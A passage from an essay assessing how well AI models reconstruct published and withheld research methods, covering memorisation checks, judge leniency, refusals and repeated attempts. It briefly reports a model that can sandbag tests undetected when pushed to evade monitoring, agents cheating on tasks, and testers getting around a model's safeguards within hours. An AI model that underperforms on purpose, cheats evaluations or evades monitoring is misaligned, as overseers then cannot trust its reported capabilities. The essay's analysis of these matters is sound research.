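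Better questions helped more on the harder benchmarks. When Opus both wrote and answered the questions, Haiku fixed 52% of its programming errors. When Haiku wrote its own questions, it often asked about side issues, such as whether to add type annotations, and missed the bug. Similarly, a true clue is of little use to someone working on the wrong part of a method.

### How loose the limit may be

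The measured number of bits is only an upper bound on the guidance a model needs, because a better guide or a better set of questions might lead it to the idea with fewer. Letting GPT-6 Astra submit eight candidate ideas instead of one cut its median under the looser judge from 63.7 to 53.1 bits, while its median under the stricter judge barely changed. Summarising its earlier work differently then reduced the median under the stricter judge from 74.9 to 68.1 bits. Switching the guide from Fable 5 to Opus 5 made almost no difference to Opus 5's median.

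The procedure also uses more bits than necessary. It gives all 11 types of contribution equal probability, so identifying the type always takes 3.5 bits. If half of all papers presented new methods, a generator that assigned that type a probability of one half would need only one bit to identify it.

The true chance of success could be vastly higher than the lower limit, which counts only the route the guide took. Under the stricter judge, the success that needed the least guidance was on a robotics paper and took 30.7 bits, which gives a limit of about 1 in 1.7 billion. Yet InsightPro's best system came close to the mechanism of at least 11% of its target papers within ten proposals per paper. The two tests used different papers, judges and tools, and memorisation may have helped InsightPro, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The limit is probably far too low to use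 as an estimate, at least for the easier papers.

A model's tiny chance of producing one particular idea is also weak evidence of whether it has good ideas. A language model can write good paragraphs even though it is very unlikely to produce any specific paragraph word for word. Compression cost is more useful for comparing models that follow the same procedure. For example, under the looser judge, GLM 5.3 needed a median of 53.4 bits on the development papers, while GLM 5.2 needed 100.6. Both have the same initial training, so the improvement came from later training.

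### An idea without a recipe

The stricter judge accepts proposals that leave out datasets, model sizes, settings, numerical constants and the exact form of a formula. Someone would still have to supply these to turn a passing proposal into a working procedure.

The judge also works from Opus 5's summary of each paper. This may have given Opus 5 a small advantage as a generator, since it was trying to match a description written by another copy of itself. Wen and colleagues noticed some vague wording in the proposals, which could help a weak idea pass, but did not find more serious attempts to exploit the judge.

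The guide has access to the answer, which is a bigger limitation for anyone hoping to uncover a secret. It steers the generator away from wrong approaches, can check privately whether a proposal would pass, and can return to an earlier question after a failure. An outsider's model has no such help, and even if it reached the right idea once in many attempts, it would still have to distinguish that idea from the wrong ones.

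Models seem weak at judging which ideas will work. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that six language models wrote using only literature available in 2025 with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the human researchers in broad direction but fell far behind them in concrete approach and likelihood of success.

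## When do the scores mislead?

A reconstruction score can be too high because the model remembered the answer or the judge was lenient. It can be too low because the agent was weak, had a small budget or got only one try. These errors can be large. In one 2025 benchmark, changing only the judge model raised the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to human work from 14% to 82%. Even an accurate score applies only to published methods. Scores for secret methods would probably be lower.

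### Remembering instead of reconstructing

A model can learn a published method without seeing the paper, from code, blog posts, lecture notes or later papers that use the method.

To keep models from relying on memory, researchers usually test them on papers published after the models' knowledge cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) found that agents did worse on papers from after the cutoff than on earlier ones. We would expect this if memory helped with the older papers, but the newer papers may also have been harder.

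The cutoff dates are often uncertain, and the InquiTree researchers had to estimate some of them. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) uses the release month for DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3 and a provisional date of April 2025 for Qwen models, and warns that such dates don't identify what a model knows. A release month is a cautious choice, since a model can't have trained on papers that appeared after its release. A cutoff date that is too early is worse, because it lets in papers that the model has seen. A paper's date can also mislead, since a paper from a July conference may have been online since January.

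Another check is to give the model a paper's title and ask what the paper did, as Wen and colleagues did before measuring compression cost. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models this question about ten papers each. With a sample this small, a model that recognised none of the ten could still plausibly know up to a quarter of the full set. A model may also know a method but not the paper's title, perhaps because it saw only the code. *IdeaScientist* acknowledges that it can't prove the models were unaware of every target paper.

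Experimenters can also look for signs of recall in what the model writes. ReproBAIT's code comparison would catch copied code but not a remembered design implemented in new code. Judge models can look for less literal signs. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge's verdicts on memorisation matched the combined verdict of five experts 89% of the time. But the judge and the experts could all miss a model that recalled the answer and then wrote a plausible derivation.

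Hiding the names is a more active test. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was dark energy and grey dust, two proposed explanations for why distant supernovae look faint. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it could see the names. When the researchers replaced every name, it was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

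The researchers conclude that the model behaves as though it is recalling the history instead of judging the explanations, but their control cases make this less certain. They invented two of the five episodes, so the model could not have read about them, yet its accuracy on those two also fell without the names, from 83% to 25%. The names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what the quantities meant. On the episode about Einstein and Lorentz, the model was right every time with or without the names. Either it recognised the episode without them or the episode was easy.

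### Models that stop at a chosen date

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. *SciTBERT* (2026) trained a separate model of scientific and technological text for each year from 2013 to 2025. Each model's tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, was also built only from text of that year or earlier, because a later vocabulary could reveal new terms. These models learn by filling in missing words and can't write a program or a proposal, so they can't take most of the tests covered so far.

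Experimenters also have to check that no text from after the cutoff got into the training data. A scanned book from 1900 may have a modern introduction, for example, or a file may carry the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used questions about 2,344 historical events to test models trained on historical text. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A wrong answer is only weak evidence against one unless the model can answer questions about earlier events. If it knows only 2% of the events before 1913, it will probably miss nearly all the later ones even with some leakage. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove the data is clean either, because the model may have learned it from a modern account.

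*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, uses a different check. It measures how well the model predicts the text for each year in year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after 1840. Prediction should get worse after the model's training cutoff. But it also got worse for another model whose training data included the test text itself, so changes in style or subject probably explain some of the decline.

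Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version of this experiment. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence.

Asking a model trained on text up to 1911 to rediscover general relativity would be a good test in one respect, because success would be easy to recognise. The theory explains an extra drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers had already measured. But the training text would contain a lot of help. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he predicted that gravity bends light. The experimenters, who know the answer, would also have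 to ask for a theory of gravity without hinting at curved spacetime.

A failure would be harder to interpret. A model limited to text from before 1911 would have far less to train on than modern models do, so it might fail because it reasons poorly in general. All date-limited models have this problem to some degree, and an earlier cutoff makes it worse.

### A result that depends on the judge

*AI-Researcher* (2025) introduced Scientist-Bench, a benchmark whose headline number depends on the judge. An AI system received instructions and reference papers for each of 22 published machine-learning projects, developed a method and wrote its own paper. Judge models then compared that paper with the human original on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). A paper counted as comparable if it scored −1 or higher, even if it was somewhat worse than the original.

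Five judges rated the same papers, 16 times each. The researchers also tested most of the judges on 32 pairs of similar conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, to see whether they preferred the accepted one.

| Judge model | Average rating | Papers rated comparable | Preferred the accepted submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.53 | 81.82% | 81.25% |
| o1-mini | −1.09 | 54.55% | Not tested |
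| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −1.70 | 22.73% | 81.25% |
| o3-mini | −1.51 | 13.64% | 90.62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 | 13.64% | 90.62% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, 18 of the 22 papers counted as comparable to human work, but with o3-mini only three did. The two judges' average ratings differ by only about one point on a seven-point scale, but they fall on either side of the −1 threshold, so the choice of threshold turned a moderate difference in leniency into a sixfold difference in the number of papers counted as comparable.

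The check on conference papers didn't reveal this problem. Both judges usually preferred the accepted submission, so both could rank papers reasonably well. But a judge can rank papers well and still put the line for "comparable" in the wrong place. If a judge adds a point to every rating, its ranking stays the same but many more papers can pass.

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart found the same pattern in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026). They had ten models mark answers to general questions as right or wrong. Changing the judge moved leniency by as much as 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 points, while accuracy seldom changed much. There is no obvious reason to expect scientific papers to be easier to grade consistently than these questions.

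Studies disagree about how well language models judge scientific ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings on any measure. Experts rated weak ideas harshly, whereas the models rated almost everything as acceptable. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. In their work on InsightPro, Liu and colleagues compared newer models with three experts on 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with one another (0.57). The correlation for the weaker Qwen3.8-27B was 0.43.

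The best current judge models may agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but experts don't agree very much. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two people with relevant training preferred the same report from a pair only 58% of the time, and a judge model agreed with individual people 68% of the time, though this covered just ten pairs. Three people who graded each step of replication attempts for *ReplicatorBench* (2026) reached only moderate agreement (0.591, where 1 is perfect). Liu and colleagues found that experts and judges had the most trouble agreeing on soundness, which is a problem for reconstruction because soundness is the quality most closely related to whether a proposed method would work.

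A detailed rubric makes scores depend less on a judge's overall opinion, but judges can still make many errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well judge models check individual requirements in research and coding tasks, and found substantial noise. Weaker judges were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Majority voting helped, but each extra vote helped less. Voting also can't correct an error that all the judges share. This is a reason for caution about results like those in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026), where three language models were the only reviewers of 75 AI-written papers.

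Even a test scored by an objective program can depend on a judgement about cheating. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how its researchers detected and treated rule-breaking. Counting an answer obtained by cheating as a success overstates the agent's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the agent might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there.

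### Weak agents, small budgets and refusals

A low score may reflect the choice of agent more than the difficulty of the task. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tested five AI systems on ten research problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) coordinates GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, an open model, cost about $2,000 and solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one of the five systems, but someone who had tested only the Kimi K3 system might have concluded that all ten were too hard for AI.

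Many reconstruction tests leave out the strongest models or use agents that are now a year or two old. Their scores are probably lower limits on what current agents can do, unless memorisation or lenient grading has inflated them.

Small budgets have a similar effect, but only on agents that would use a larger one. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on computer-security tasks with limits of 50 million or 100 million tokens per attempt. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, performance kept improving up to those limits. But RECLAIM's agents left most of their computing budgets unused, so larger budgets would probably have helped little unless the agents also worked differently.

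Refusals can give a capable model a score of zero or, as with Claude Fable 5 in ReproBAIT, remove it from the results altogether. Whether to count a refusal as a failure depends on the question. It should count if we want to know what an ordinary user could do with the public version. It shouldn't count if we want to know what the model could do for its own developer, or for somebody who gets past the safeguards. Developers sometimes give outside evaluators a version that refuses less, as OpenAI did for security testing of GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute also needed only six hours of expert work to find a way around that model's safeguards for malicious security requests, so a refusal may only delay a skilled user. (OpenAI later changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.)

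A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can underperform in tests undetected when testers push it to evade monitoring. This is not evidence that it does so unprompted. There is no sign that deliberate failure affected the reconstruction tests, though it would be hard to notice.

### Ten tries instead of one

Many of these tests give an agent one attempt at each task, while an outsider who wants a secret method can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

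$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The best agent on RECLAIM's papers without code succeeded 15% of the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

An agent's attempts at the same paper are usually not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a method once is likely to misunderstand it again. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 15% of papers and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 15%, but ten attempts at each paper solve no more papers than one attempt would. Most real agents probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

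GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of expert-level security tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% within five attempts, so the extra attempts removed most of the failures. If each independent attempt had a 66.7% chance of success on every task, five attempts would have solved 99.6% of them, so some tasks were evidently much harder for the model than others.

Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. If the outsider has to pick one of the ten attempts at random, they still have a 15% chance of being right.

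When most attempts are wrong, an imperfect check can pass more wrong attempts than correct ones. Suppose 15 of 100 attempts are correct, and a check passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. On average, it would pass 13.5 correct attempts and 17 wrong ones. Only about 44% of the attempts that pass would be correct, even though the check classifies most attempts correctly.

Mathematics has unusually good checks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. More than 40% of these results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Such a check makes even a low success rate very useful, because the computer can reject the failures.

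For a training method, the nearest equivalent is to run it and measure the result, which can take a lot of resources. Predicting the result takes fewer resources but is less reliable. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system on unpublished ideas for prompting language models, which experts had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea or a baseline method would do better for 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). A coin flip would get 50%, and with so few pairs the difference could easily be luck.

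### Tests on unpublished work

A few tests use unpublished work, which removes most of the problem of memorisation. Some of the best evidence comes from mathematics. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (February 2026) posed ten questions from their own research and at first released the answers only in encrypted form. That round was informal, but for the next, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to referee the proofs.

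Each of the ten problems in the June round had a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors had first tried their problems on several leading models, and none of those models solved any of the ten. This screening makes the score lower than it would be on typical unpublished results. Even so, at least one of the four systems in the main test gave an acceptable proof for seven of the problems.

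Some of those successes depended on published work, even though the answers themselves were unpublished. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a similar one, and several of the solutions repeated phrases and labels from that paper without citing it. On another problem, a system found a correct proof by a different route from the human one, which is a functional match but not a method match. The referees also often complained that the AI proofs covered routine steps in detail and treated the hardest ones superficially.

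Proofs differ from most withheld methods because the problem statement specifies exactly what the solver has to establish, and any valid proof will do. An outsider trying to reproduce a company's training method seldom has such a precise target.

OpenAI tested its models on 20 problems from its own unpublished work, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The models had the relevant code and logs and had to diagnose the cause. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that the best of three models succeeded 5.8% of the time. That score was too low by an unknown amount, because some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. OpenAI gives this as one reason for dropping the test in its GPT-5.6 system card.

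Another OpenAI test uses 41 bugs from internal research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%. This is strong performance on unpublished material, assuming OpenAI kept it out of the training data. But the models worked inside the company's own code, with far more information than an outsider would have.

The tests closest to an outsider's situation are much smaller. ReproBAIT included one tool with secret code, but tested it on a measure that proved too easy. The co-scientist's hypothesis about phage tails matched an unpublished finding, but this was a single case, and a closely related paper was already public. Gracia's reverse-engineering tests concern one company's program. No published study appears to have taken a varied set of secret methods, given models only what the owners had disclosed, and measured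 how often the models recovered the rest.

### From published papers to secret methods

Without such a study, any estimate for secret methods has to start from scores on published ones, and several differences between the two suggest that those scores are too high.

Researchers are supposed to write papers that readers can understand, and reviewers complain when a step is missing. Some benchmarks also remove papers that give too little detail. A company protecting a method will instead want to hide whatever an informed reader would be least likely to guess.

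Deliberate omissions are probably harder for a model to fill in, on average, than accidental ones, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. Some deliberate omissions can be easy to fill in, because a cautious company may withhold everything by default, including a lot of standard practice.

The tests also usually supply a goal, suitable data and a way to measure progress. An outsider may have to find all of these, and each missing one should lower the chance of success. This matters less for a product the outsider can buy and test, since the product provides a goal and some way to measure progress.

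Published papers mostly report methods that worked, so an agent can safely assume that a working method exists. The same is true of a secret method behind a successful product, but not of a rumoured method, which an outsider could spend months trying to reconstruct before learning that it never worked.

Other differences suggest that the scores are too low. A determined competitor can use the best model available, pay for many attempts and have experts correct the agent's mistakes. It may also hire people who know part of the method, or wait for other researchers to publish something similar. The models also keep improving. GPT-6 Astra solved two more of First Proof's problems in October than OpenAI's earlier model did in June, although the problems were different.

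The same published score could be too high or too low, depending on how much computing power someone has. Some training methods show their value only in very large runs, and OpenAI warns that success in its small training test does not demonstrate the ability to run training at the largest scale. The score would be too high for someone with one GPU, who may reconstruct a method correctly but have no way to confirm it. It could be too low for a rival laboratory, which may have thousands of times more computing power than any of these tests allowed.

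It is unclear whether companies' secret methods are further from the published literature than the methods in these tests. Some probably contain ideas that nobody outside the company has thought of. Others may be ordinary techniques with carefully chosen settings, which an agent could find by search if it had a good measure of progress.

These effects don't simply cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reproduces 15% of published papers, and that deliberate omissions cut its chance on a secret method to 3%. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, higher than the original score. But if the outsider can't tell which attempts worked, the chance of picking a successful one is still 3%.
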